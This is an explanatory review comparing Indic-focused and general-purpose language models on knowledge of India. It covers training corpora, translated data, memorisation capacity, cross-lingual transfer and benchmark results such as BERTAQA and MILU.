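# Indic-focused and general-purpose language models on facts about India: what regional training data buys and costs

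## Indian-built models, general models and what counts as local knowledge

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Most people use general-purpose models from a few American and Chinese companies, which train them on broad multilingual text without targeting any one region. Since late 2023, Indian companies and universities have released Indic-focused models, which they train or adapt with a deliberately large share of Indian-language or India-related text. Their developers hope these models will work better in Indian languages and often that they will give better answers about India too, but a model can achieve either aim without the other.

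*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which folk song people in Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, sing to propitiate the deities Shiva and Durga. The answer is Goura geet. This is a local question, because its answer is a fact about one region. An example of a global question is which planet is the largest in the solar system. Both have a single short answer, and a model that handles English can parse either, but the answers differ in how often they appear in training text. Jupiter's size is given in many textbooks and encyclopaedias in every major language, while Goura geet probably appears in a few school and examination books, some pages about Chhattisgarh, and not much else. A model can therefore easily know about Jupiter and get the song wrong. To say that a model knows a fact means only that it produces the right answer when asked.

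### The stages of training

Before training starts, software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It splits some languages into much smaller pieces than others. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, reports in *Sarvam 1*, its account of one of its early models, that existing multilingual models often use four to eight tokens for a word in an Indian script, compared with about 1.4 for an English word. The startup's own tokenizer uses 1.4 to 2.1. Developers usually report the size of a training set in tokens, so figures based on different tokenizers are not directly comparable. Sarvam AI estimates that its 2 trillion Indian-language tokens contain as much information as 6 to 8 trillion tokens from other popular tokenizers.

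A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model retains from its training text. The number in a model's name is usually its parameter count, so Llama-2 7B, from the American company Meta, has about 7 billion. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make each correct token more likely. Training from scratch means starting pretraining with random parameters.

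A cheaper route is continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on new raw text. Sarvam AI's *OpenHathi Series* (2023) describes an early Indian case. Llama-2 7B could output Devanagari, the script of Hindi, but Meta had trained it on very little Hindi. Sarvam AI added 16,000 tokens to the model's 32,000-token vocabulary so that Hindi words would break into fewer pieces. It then trained the model to recover original paragraphs from their translations. In a further phase, it trained the model on text with alternating Hindi and English sentences, so that the model had to use each Hindi sentence to predict the English one that followed.

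After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with suitable answers, which mainly shapes how it responds. In *Airavata*, Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024) tuned OpenHathi on about 385,000 examples in English and Hindi, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Roughly nine in ten of the Hindi requests and answers were machine-translated from English. Employees of the American software company Databricks wrote one of the source collections, Dolly. Such examples can teach a model to follow requests in Hindi, but they contain little information about India.

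Several of the newest Indian models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. According to Agarwal and Jain's *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam-30B has 32 billion parameters in total but uses only 2.4 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. An ordinary, or dense, model with 30 billion parameters uses all of them for every token, so total parameter counts alone are not enough to compare the two models' sizes.

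Jain and colleagues test closed-book recall. Each model receives only the question, with no document or search, and must answer from what its parameters retain from training. Many older tests in Indian languages supply a passage and check whether the model can find the answer in it, which is closer to testing reading comprehension.

### Built in India, trained on Indian languages, informed about India

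Announcements of Indian models tend to conflate three properties. CIO&Leader's *BharatGen to Launch 17B-Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model*, for example, praises Param2, a model from BharatGen, a consortium around the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, for being built in India, supporting 22 Indian languages and being trained on Indian data. A model can have all three properties, but they don't establish how many facts about India it can recall. It is also not hard to find models that have any one of these properties without the other two.

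Agarwal and Jain list several Indian systems for scientific research, including ZenteiQ's BrahmAI and Shodh AI's Project Skanda. An Indian team can build such a tool without including any Tamil or any history of Tamil Nadu.

BactrianX-llama-7B, which Gala and colleagues used as a comparison, was developed outside India. Its developers tuned a Llama model for Hindi and other languages, using machine-translated instructions from Dolly and a similar American collection, with answers generated by ChatGPT. No part of this training was designed to teach the model facts about India.

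Llama 2 is a foreign model with hardly any Hindi, but it has some knowledge of India because people write a great deal about India in English. *DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) tested it and three other foreign models on identifying Indian foods, crafts, rituals and landmarks from English descriptions. The models' success varied considerably from state to state, and Indian-language training is an unlikely source for much of the knowledge they showed.

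The most common confusion is between Indian-language text and text about India. OpenHathi was Indian-built and trained on a good deal of Hindi, but much of that Hindi was translated from English. Hindi Wikipedia had about 150,000 articles in 2023, around 2% of the English count, so Sarvam AI machine-translated English material, chiefly Wikipedia, to give the model what the company called world knowledge in Hindi. The corpus for Sarvam-1 also favours general knowledge. It contains a large amount of synthetic text, meaning text that other models generate, and has eight times the concentration of scientific and technical content found in a leading open collection of Indian-language web text. The samples Sarvam AI published, a passage of algebra in Hindi and a passage of astronomy in Odia, would not teach a model facts about India.

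### Three origins

Agarwal and Jain, who work at the agency that runs India's national identity system, sort Indian models into tiers by how much of the development happened in India. In Tier 1, which they call fully indigenous, an Indian organisation trains the model from scratch on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian-sourced data. In Tier 2, an Indian organisation develops the model but may rely on foreign cloud computing, foreign training software or a mixture of global and Indian data. Tier 3 covers foreign models that an Indian organisation tunes or otherwise adapts.

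They assign tiers to four of the seven models below. The tiers for the other three, OpenHathi, Airavata and Sarvam-M, come from applying the same definitions to what their developers report.

| Model | Public release | Starting point | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHathi | December 2023 | Llama-2 7B (Meta) | 7 billion | Tier 3 |
| Airavata | January 2024 | OpenHathi, hence Llama 2 | 7 billion | Tier 3 |
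| Krutrim-2 | February 2025 | Mistral-NeMo architecture; initial weights undisclosed | 12 billion | Tier 2 |
| Sarvam-M | May 2025 | Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | Tier 3 |
| Sarvam-30B | March 2026 | From scratch | 32 billion, 2.4 billion active | Tier 1 |
| Sarvam-105B | March 2026 | From scratch | 106 billion, 10.3 billion active | Tier 1 |
| Param2 | February 2026 | From scratch, by BharatGen's account | 17 billion, 2.4 billion active | Tier 1, provisional |

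The two large Sarvam models are the clearest examples of Indian-built models. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on computers provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, makes the same distinction between these models and the earlier Sarvam-M. Agarwal and Jain classify Param2 as provisional because they have not verified that it meets every criterion.

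*Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenHathi in one place as pretrained from scratch and in another as a fine-tuned Llama. Sarvam AI's own account confirms that the model is based on Llama.

Krutrim-2 is hard to classify. Krutrim, the AI company of the Indian ride-hailing group Ola, writes that it built the model on the architecture of Mistral-NeMo, from the French company Mistral, and pretrained it on a mixture that includes hundreds of billions of Indian-language tokens. An architecture specifies the number of layers, their width and how they connect, but not the values of the parameters. Krutrim has not made clear whether it started with random parameters or with the ones Mistral had already trained. If it used Mistral's, Krutrim-2 would look more like a Tier 3 model, with whatever Mistral's training data had put into it.

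The tiers serve funding policy but are a poor guide to what a model knows. Agarwal and Jain acknowledge that even Tier 1's "significant share" has no number attached. Sarvam AI writes that a substantial portion of its multilingual training text went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but it also gives no figure.

### From Llama 2 to training from scratch

Indian research groups were training small language models from scratch well before the chatbot boom. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, released IndicBERT in 2020 for analysing text and IndicBART in 2021 for generating it. The open release of Llama 2 in 2023 made adapting an existing model the quick way to get a much larger one. OpenHathi and Airavata were built this way for Hindi, and *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of Indian-language AI research, describes similar projects for Tamil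 and Odia. Airavata's developers and the Tamil developers both translated collections of English instructions.

Training from scratch began to catch up in 2024. Krutrim released the 7-billion-parameter Krutrim-1 that January. In August Sarvam AI posted an early checkpoint of a 2-billion-parameter model. It finished the model later that year as Sarvam-1, using 1,024 graphics processors for five days. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik and colleagues (2025) presented a model they trained from scratch on Hindi and English alone.

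Developers also continued to adapt existing models. In May 2025 Sarvam AI returned to a foreign base with Sarvam-M, named for the Mistral model it was built on. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes a long programme of tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The company put about a third of its tuning examples into Indian languages. It also identified the roughly 5% of examples that needed culturally or locally relevant answers and regenerated those answers to suit an Indian setting.

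Public money changed the scale of Indian model-building. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at 10,372 crore rupees, or about 104 billion. Sarvam AI unveiled its 30B and 105B models at a government summit in February 2026 and in March released their parameters for anyone to download. It had trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) gives a figure of about 22 trillion training tokens for Param2. Sarvam AI has since withdrawn Sarvam-M, an earlier model, from its service and directs users to Sarvam-105B.

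### Kinds of local knowledge

More Indian-language text can help a model only with facts that people write down in Indian languages, and many facts about India, such as the national facts taught in school, are readily available in English. Jain and colleagues, for example, ask which body India set up in 1982 to coordinate rural finance (NABARD, the national agricultural bank). They drew their questions from school textbooks and guides to the civil service examinations, wrote them in English, and then had a model translate them into 19 Indian languages. Such facts have a fair chance of appearing in the training data of a general-purpose model trained on plenty of English text.

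The language of professional and administrative facts varies with the level of government. Another of their questions is when section 29A, a legal definition of "electronic record", came into effect. The authoritative text of a national statute and much of the legal commentary on it are in English. District notices about farm subsidies and farmers' advice to each other about local pests are often in the language of the state. KissanAI, an agricultural startup that worked with Sarvam AI on OpenHathi, collected its training conversations from a chatbot that served farmers in several languages.

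Facts about individual states are probably recorded in Indian languages more often than national facts are. *SANSKRITI* (2025) has 21,853 questions and answers covering all 28 states and 8 union territories, on subjects from festivals and cuisine to transport and nightlife. Official languages differ by state, with Kannada in Karnataka and Hindi and Urdu in Uttar Pradesh. A fact of interest mainly inside Karnataka is more likely to appear in a Kannada newspaper or schoolbook than in an English one, but general web collections contain very little Kannada. Vaidya and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.0145% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Hindi, which has over 500 million speakers in India, makes up less than 0.2%.

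The same presumption holds for everyday custom, to the extent that people write it down. Seth and colleagues argue that the web misses what many communities know, so they collected this knowledge from people directly. They surveyed participants about the things that mattered in their state's culture, then had pairs from the same state play a guessing game in which one player described an item in at most five clues and the other had two guesses. The clues drew on associations that a reference work would be unlikely to record. For the city of Benaras, for example, a speaker might mention the film *Don* and leave out the city's famous temple. They also object to Wikipedia's description of the dosa, a crisp South Indian dish, as crepe-like, a comparison that the people who cook it would not make. More Hindi or Tamil web text would capture some of this knowledge, but web text in any language lacks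 what people pass on only in speech.

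## How facts in training text become facts a model can recall

A model can recall a fact about India only if someone has written it down and a developer has collected the document and kept it through cleaning. The fact also has to appear in training often enough, preferably in varied wording, for the parameters to retain it. The model then has to retrieve it when asked, perhaps in a different language. A fact such as the name of Chhattisgarh's Goura geet can be lost at any of these steps, and adding Indian text helps more at some steps than at others.

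### From web page to corpus

*IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes in unusual detail how AI4Bharat and its partners built Sangraha, a corpus of 251 billion tokens covering 22 Indian languages and some English. They call 64 billion of these tokens verified. Most of that text comes from websites that volunteers inspected before software copied them, and the volunteers rejected toxic sites and sites with obvious machine translation. The team also ran text-recognition software on about 507,000 PDF files, including 4,315 schoolbooks, about 31,000 records of debates in Parliament and the state assemblies, and some 74,000 All India Radio news bulletins. Such material is likely to contain facts about individual states.

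Cleaning then removes some of what the team collected. Most of the scans came from the Internet Archive, where the team skipped files in seven languages, including Maithili and Konkani, because the text-recognition software was not suited to them. The team also dropped blurry scans and files of under 25 pages. Many of the short files were receipts or comics, but the page minimum would also exclude a short local pamphlet.

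Another 24 billion tokens came from two multilingual web collections. The team trained a simple statistical model on the verified text and used it to discard documents from these collections whose wording was too improbable. This filter removed about 3% of the Telugu documents, 11% of the Hindi and 41% of the Malayalam. Because it scores only wording, it can remove an awkwardly written page about a village festival along with spam. Deduplication software also deletes near-identical documents, so a fact that many sites copied from one press release may survive in only one document.

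The amount of text that remains varies enormously by language. Sangraha has 34.5 billion tokens of Hindi, but its text in Dogri, a language of the Jammu region, is only about 60,000 tokens, shorter than a typical novel.

Sarvam-2T, the corpus behind Sarvam-1, is much larger, but its contents are less clear. Sarvam AI gave Hindi about 20% of its 2 trillion Indian-language tokens and divided the rest almost evenly among nine other languages. For training, it added a roughly equal amount of English, along with computer code. It has not said what proportion of the corpus is synthetic. It also reports that the corpus has half as much coverage of "potentially sensitive topics" as Sangraha. It does not define this category, which could include local politics and religion.

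### What translation adds

The remaining 163 billion tokens of Sangraha, nearly two-thirds of the corpus, are synthetic. The team translated English Wikimedia text into 14 Indian languages, which produced about 90 billion tokens. They then used software to respell the translations in Latin letters, which many Indians use when typing informally, and this added another 72 billion. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, takes this approach furthest, with 2.83 trillion tokens, all derived from English documents.

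Good translation changes a document's language but not its facts. Training on Kannada translations gives a model practice in Kannada vocabulary and grammar, and presents in Kannada some facts that the model might otherwise recall only in English. It cannot supply facts that the English sources lack, so if no English page in the collection mentions Goura geet, no translation will either. Wikimedia contains many articles about India, so translating them exposes the model to some local facts, but only those contributors chose to cover in English.

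NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared natural and translated text by continuing the pretraining of a Nemotron Nano model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them Indic. They varied only the source of the Indic text. On MILU, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian examinations, the starting model scored 47.1. The score rose to 62.0 with natural web text from the Sangraha corpus, 60.8 with Sangraha's translated text, and 63.3 with a mixture containing more natural web and PDF text.

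Translated text therefore did nearly as well as natural text. This may not count against the argument that translated text carries few local facts, because MILU also tests broad knowledge and reasoning, and much of the gain probably came from handling the languages of the questions better. In another comparison, a mixture with the team's new translations beat one of older public corpora by 1.3 points on MILU and by 8.0 on translated arithmetic problems, roughly as expected if translation helps more with general skills than with facts about India. The team trained each mixture only once, so a difference of about a point could be chance.

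### Share and size

Developers often advertise the share of Indian text in a corpus, but the amount of local text also depends on the size of the corpus:

local tokens = share of corpus × corpus size

The table below counts text about India in any language as "local". It assumes that all of Sangraha's non-synthetic text is about India, which is generous. That text has 89 billion tokens, or 35% of Sangraha's total. The general corpus is FineWeb, an open collection of English web text with over 14 trillion words, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. Each word takes at least one token, so FineWeb has at least 14 trillion tokens. The table assumes that 1% of FineWeb is about India.

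| Corpus | Corpus size | Share about India | Local tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangraha | 251 billion tokens | 35% (assumed upper limit) | 89 billion |
| FineWeb | at least 14 trillion tokens | 1% (assumed) | at least 140 billion |

On these figures, FineWeb has more text about India than Sangraha does. The two would have equal amounts if only 0.63% of FineWeb were about India. A general-purpose model can therefore train on more text about India than an Indic-focused one, even though such text is a tiny part of its corpus.

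The comparison reverses if "local" means text in Hindi. FineWeb2, a multilingual companion to FineWeb, has 11.17 billion Hindi words, or 16 to 23 billion tokens at the tokens-per-word rates Sarvam AI reports for its tokenizer. Hindi makes up 20% of Sarvam-2T's 2 trillion tokens, or 400 billion, which is at least 17 times as many. Some of those tokens are synthetic, though, and Hindi text need not be about India.

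The total size of a corpus is also a poor guide to how well it covers any single fact. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, counted how often names appeared in their English and Persian training text. Among 113 subjects from the Persian-speaking world, such as historical figures, the median was 284 appearances in English and about 40,000 in Persian, even though the Persian text had only a third as many tokens. For globally famous subjects, the English median was 196,000.

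The English text consisted of selected educational pages and code, which may have lowered the count for Persian names. Indians also write far more in English than Iranians do, so the imbalance is probably smaller for India's national politics or history, though it could be just as large for a song from one state.

### Repetition

Models are much more likely to recall a fact that appears in many training documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to identify the people, places and things named in several large training sets. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that named both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over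 55% on questions with about 10,000.

The number of matched documents is only a rough measure of a model's exposure to a fact. In a manual check of 300 matched documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matched documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

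To test whether relevant documents in the training data cause higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data, but changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

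The researchers doubted that collecting more web text would do much to help models recall rare facts. A dataset five times as large usually brought only small gains. The same facts also tended to be common or rare across collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' document counts. But all these collections were mainly English, and the questions were general trivia. Tamil schoolbooks or state assembly debates could add facts that another English web crawl would miss.

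Varied wording probably also helps, since a user's question seldom matches a training sentence. A model might complete a sentence that appeared many times in its training text and still fail when someone asks for the same fact in other words. If every copy of a local fact comes from the same examination guide, counting the copies may overestimate how well the model has learned the fact.

### Storage

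A model also needs enough capacity to store the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity using invented people, whose birth dates, universities, employers and other details they chose at random. Because the details were random, they could calculate exactly how much information a model had stored. One bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. The invented birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so each holds about 16 bits.

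Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, mostly in different wordings, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a birth date takes up the equivalent of eight parameters. By the paper's estimate, a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

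Even a fairly small model should have room for many facts about India, but the other text in the corpus can reduce how many it stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model stored only a twentieth as much from useful facts it saw 100 times as it did without the junk. For facts it saw 1,000 times, the amount fell by a factor of only 1.3. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, much as a web address might identify a good source, cut the twentyfold loss to about twofold. A state-level fact mentioned a few dozen times among trillions of unrelated tokens is in a similar position to the facts seen 100 times, or a worse one.

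Later work gives less reason for optimism about small models. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) confirms that storage capacity grows in proportion to model size, but concludes that memorising all public facts would be difficult for models of common sizes with ordinary pretraining. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a newer estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which puts the plausible range at 2 to 4.

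Li also tested real models on 1,400 questions that ranged from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Across 93 models with known sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Release date made no measurable difference once Li allowed for size. Small models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, but this result suggests they have not become better at storing facts. Many of the questions concern computer scientists and the founding years of institutions, so the scores do not measure how much of any model's capacity goes to facts about India.

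How much a mixture-of-experts model can store depends on its total parameter count rather than the number of parameters it uses for each token. A fact stored in a rarely used expert can still be recalled when a relevant question activates that expert. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model of the same total size, even though the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that more experts improve memorisation, while reasoning depends more on computation per token.

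If the 1.3-fold penalty applies to Sarvam-30B, the model should be able to store about as much as a dense model with 25 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, its maximum is about 49 billion bits. How much of that capacity it fills with facts about India depends on its training text.

### From one language to another

A model that learns a fact from English text can recall it only some of the time when asked about it in Hindi. To answer, it has to connect the Hindi name with what it stored under the English one, and often write the answer in another script.

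In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies of OLMo-7B saved at successive stages of training could recall 1,197 facts in 12 languages. OLMo-7B is an open model trained mostly on English. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then barely improved. By 1.7 trillion tokens, the more often a fact appeared in the training text in a given language, the more likely the model was to recall it in that language, with a correlation of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale.

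The model also gave some correct answers in languages where the fact was rare. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. Such answers clustered in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so guessing may account for some of them. Transfer was broader for languages that share the Latin alphabet with English, such as Spanish and Catalan. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off very early. The team tested no Indian languages, but most of these use non-Latin scripts, so the results for Arabic or Korean are a better guide to them than those for Spanish.

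Oji and colleagues measured transfer by removing facts from the training text. They continued pretraining a small English model on several versions of a Persian corpus. With the full corpus, the model chose the right answer in Persian from five similar options 46.6% of the time. When they removed every sentence that named the subjects of the questions, accuracy fell to 32.4%. The original English model scored 26.0% before any Persian training, so transfer can explain little of the remaining accuracy. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text left accuracy at 47.2%, which rules out the smaller corpus as the cause of the drop.

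Local facts transferred worst. After the removal, the model could give the Persian answer for 41.5% of the general facts it got right in English, but only 25.0% of those about the Persian-speaking world. It got just 21% of the Persian-related questions right in English, so it usually had nothing to transfer, and the 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts. This model had only 572 million parameters, and larger models, which store more in English, may do better. Even so, transfer is likely to help a Hindi speaker much more with a question about Jupiter than with one about Goura geet.

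### Evidence from 35 Japanese and multilingual models

If recall depends on exposure in this way, models with more local-language training should do better on local questions but not necessarily on other tests. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in Japan, where many organisations have released models. They ran 35 models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. Some models were English-centred or multilingual, some were Japanese models trained from scratch, and others were English models further pretrained on Japanese. The team left out instruction-tuned versions so that differences in scores would mainly reflect pretraining.

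They then used principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together. The largest component accounted for 65% of the variation and reflected general performance in both languages. It had a correlation of 0.92 with English training, which the team measured as parameters multiplied by English tokens. Another component, with 15% of the variation, mainly reflected two tests of knowledge about Japan and one of translation from English into Japanese. Its correlation was 0.78 with Japanese training but only 0.16 with English training. On one of the knowledge tests, the models with the highest and lowest values on this component differed by about 40 percentage points.

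Models that did well in English on tests of academic subjects, arithmetic and programming also did well in Japanese, with correlations of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.98. Scores on these tests did not rise with the amount of Japanese training text. Scores on Japanese reading comprehension and common-sense questions also mostly followed general performance, although smaller models with extra Japanese training tended to beat English-centred ones on them.

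The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot prove that Japanese text caused the higher scores. The knowledge questions were also in Japanese, so a low score could partly reflect weak Japanese. But weak Japanese should have hurt reading comprehension just as much, and those scores followed a different pattern. The same two components appeared in a repeat analysis of only the 20 models trained from scratch.

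Saito and colleagues expect that elsewhere, too, training on text in a language should mainly improve a model's translation into that language and its knowledge of facts written down in it. For India, this is more plausible for state-level facts than for national ones, which are often available in English, though Hindi text may add little about Tamil Nadu.

The Japanese models also had far more local text. Developers trained the from-scratch models on 130 billion to 1.05 trillion tokens of Japanese, while Sangraha has about 25 billion tokens of natural Hindi and much less of most other Indian languages. Indian developers have made up the difference largely with translated and synthetic text, which may not improve local knowledge as much. A firmer test is to add local text to one model and hold everything else fixed, as researchers have done for Basque.

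## What changes when an existing model is trained further on local data

Testing one model before and after extra training avoids most of the problems of comparing separately developed models. Both versions have the same architecture, nearly the same number of parameters and the same earlier training, so any real change in their answers comes from the extra training.

It can still be unclear which part of the added training caused the change. Further training on Hindi web pages gives a model more practice in Hindi, more facts about India and more training overall. Developers could separate these effects by training a second copy for just as long on text with no local content, but they rarely do because of the expense. A cheaper check is to test the model before and after the added training on local and global questions, in a language it already handled well. Both scores should rise if the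 model got better in general, but only the local score should rise if it mainly gained local knowledge.

### Llama 2 before and after Basque

In *BERTAQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) ran this check for the Basque Country, a region of northern Spain and south-western France with its own language. They tested Latxa, a family of models made by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on Basque text. Most of that text came from web crawls, and news made up the largest part.

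The test has 4,756 trivia questions with three options each, split about evenly between local and global subjects. For example, one local question asks where Julian Retegi, a champion of the Basque ball game pelota, was born, and one global question asks who wrote the soundtrack for the James Bond series. The questions came from public sources in Basque, and professional translators produced an English version. The test excludes questions that require knowledge of the Basque language.

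The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the team asked the questions in English. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.54 | 47.72 (+6.18) | 64.34 | 53.26 (−11.08) |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.61 | 56.60 (+12.99) | 70.36 | 67.47 (−2.89) |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.15 | 62.61 (+13.46) | 77.68 | 73.62 (−4.06) |

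All three model sizes improved on local questions and got worse on global ones. The questions were in English, so the models must have learned facts from Basque text and recalled them in another language, rather than simply getting better at Basque. After correcting for guessing, on the assumption that answers are random whenever the model lacks the fact, the 70B model's score rose from about 24% to about 44% on local questions and fell from 67% to 60% on global ones.

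Among the models without this Basque training, local and global scores were strongly correlated (0.84). Etxaniz and colleagues suggest that developers were all balancing local and global text in roughly the same way. Latxa departs from that pattern, as expected given its unusual training mix.

The trade-off disappeared when the same questions were asked in Basque. The further training that produced Latxa raised Llama 2 70B's score from 37.39 to 64.85 on local questions and from 54.22 to 72.24 on global ones. Much of this gain probably came from better comprehension of Basque.

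### When the trade is worth making

For someone who asks in English, the answer depends on how many of the questions are local. Let *p* be the share of local questions, *G* the gain on them in percentage points, and *L* the loss on global questions:

overall change = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Further training raises overall accuracy when *p*, the share of questions that are local, is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the accuracy gained on local questions and *L* is the accuracy lost on the others. This break-even share is about 23% for the 70B model (4.06 ÷ (13.46 + 4.06)), 18% for the 13B model and 64% for the 7B model.

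The calculation assumes that every question matters equally and that users' questions are about as hard as the ones in the test. Lucky guesses do not affect it because correcting for them multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. With roughly 2,400 questions in each half of the test, chance can move a score by a point or two, so the difference between 18% and 23% means little, but the 7B model's loss is far too large to be due to chance.

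The weakest assumption is that the user would otherwise use the original Llama 2. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 with no Basque focus, scored 59.56 on local questions and 84.74 on global ones. Latxa 70B scores higher overall than Llama 3 70B only if more than about 78% of the questions are local. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.17 on local questions and 91.68 on global ones, both higher than Latxa's scores, so it would beat Latxa on any mix of the two.

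These models are now several generations old, and their scores date from 2024. But they illustrate how local data can clearly improve a model and still leave it a worse choice than a newer general-purpose one. A Basque developer could have applied the same training to Llama 3, but might have gained less, since Llama 3 already answered more of the questions correctly.

### Llama 2 before and after Indian languages

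Indian developers adapted the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at about the same time, with much weaker results. The evidence comes from *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which collected nearly 80,000 multiple-choice questions in ten Indian languages and English from more than 1,500 national and state examinations. GPT-4o translated about a quarter of the questions from English to fill gaps in subjects that had too few.

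MILU covers 41 subjects and mixes local facts with general schoolwork. One question asks what kind of waves FASTag, India's electronic toll system, uses. Another asks what percentage of his income Shyam saves, which requires arithmetic but no knowledge of India. A higher MILU score can therefore reflect better knowledge of India, better arithmetic or better command of the language.

GPT-4o had the highest average score, at 74.7%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.7%. Llama-3.1-70B was the best open model at 64.4%. Krutrim's model scored 42.3%, and the small Sarvam-1 scored 30.3%, slightly below Google's Gemma 2 model of similar size. Most of the 16 models adapted to a single Indian language scored between 23% and 32% in that language. Random guessing would score about 25%.

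Verma and colleagues also compared the adapted models with Llama 2 itself. The table shows the differences in Hindi, in percentage points, for prompts with zero, one or five worked examples.

| Model | Compared with | No examples | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHathi | Llama-2-7B | −0.28 | −0.25 | +0.58 |
| Airavata | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +1.70 | +2.40 | +3.11 |
| Gajendra | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.73 | +0.92 | +3.22 |

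The results for other languages were no better. A Telugu model gained at most 1.3 points, a Tamil model lost slightly in every setting, and one Marathi model lost more than 2 points.

Even the gains for Airavata and Gajendra are smaller than they look, because they were measured against the chat version of Llama 2, which did worse on Hindi questions than the base version. OpenHathi is a more direct baseline for Airavata, which was fine-tuned from it. With five examples in the prompt, OpenHathi scored 29.2% and Airavata 28.7%.

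### Why the Indian gains were so small

Scores this close to chance cannot reliably distinguish a model that knows very little from one that knows slightly more, but a large improvement can still be detected. When Etxaniz and colleagues asked local questions in Basque, Llama 2 7B scored 34.9%, less than 2 points above chance, and its Latxa version scored 49.5%. MILU's examination questions may be harder than trivia, but a gain of that size in Hindi would have been visible.

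Flaws in the test do not explain the result either. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports an audit of MILU that removed 3,567 questions and repaired another 751. Many were incomplete or referred to a missing figure or passage. Three recent models scored only 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version.

OpenHathi's weak base model, Llama 2, is a more likely explanation for its poor result. Llama-3.1-8B, with no Indian adaptation, scored 42.7% in Hindi, about 13 points more than OpenHathi. The best Hindi adaptation, AryaBhatta, which was built on Gemma, reached 40.1%. In 2024, choosing a newer base model raised Hindi scores far more than adapting an old one. But Latxa also started from Llama 2 and improved a great deal, so the base model cannot be the whole explanation.

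Verma and colleagues suspect that developers used too little text in each language and relied too much on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested neither idea, but their results for another model make the first more plausible. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi has only 4 billion parameters, yet it scored 51.4% in Hindi, almost the same as in English. No smaller open model reached 35%. Its advantage carried over partly to Marathi, which uses the same script, but barely to Gujarati or Tamil. The results show that a small model can do well on these questions with suitable training, though the size of the gain is unknown because the comparison did not include the original Nemotron.

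Airavata's instructions, most of them translated from English, probably also added little. Enough translated text can still raise MILU scores, as it did in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's comparison with natural text.

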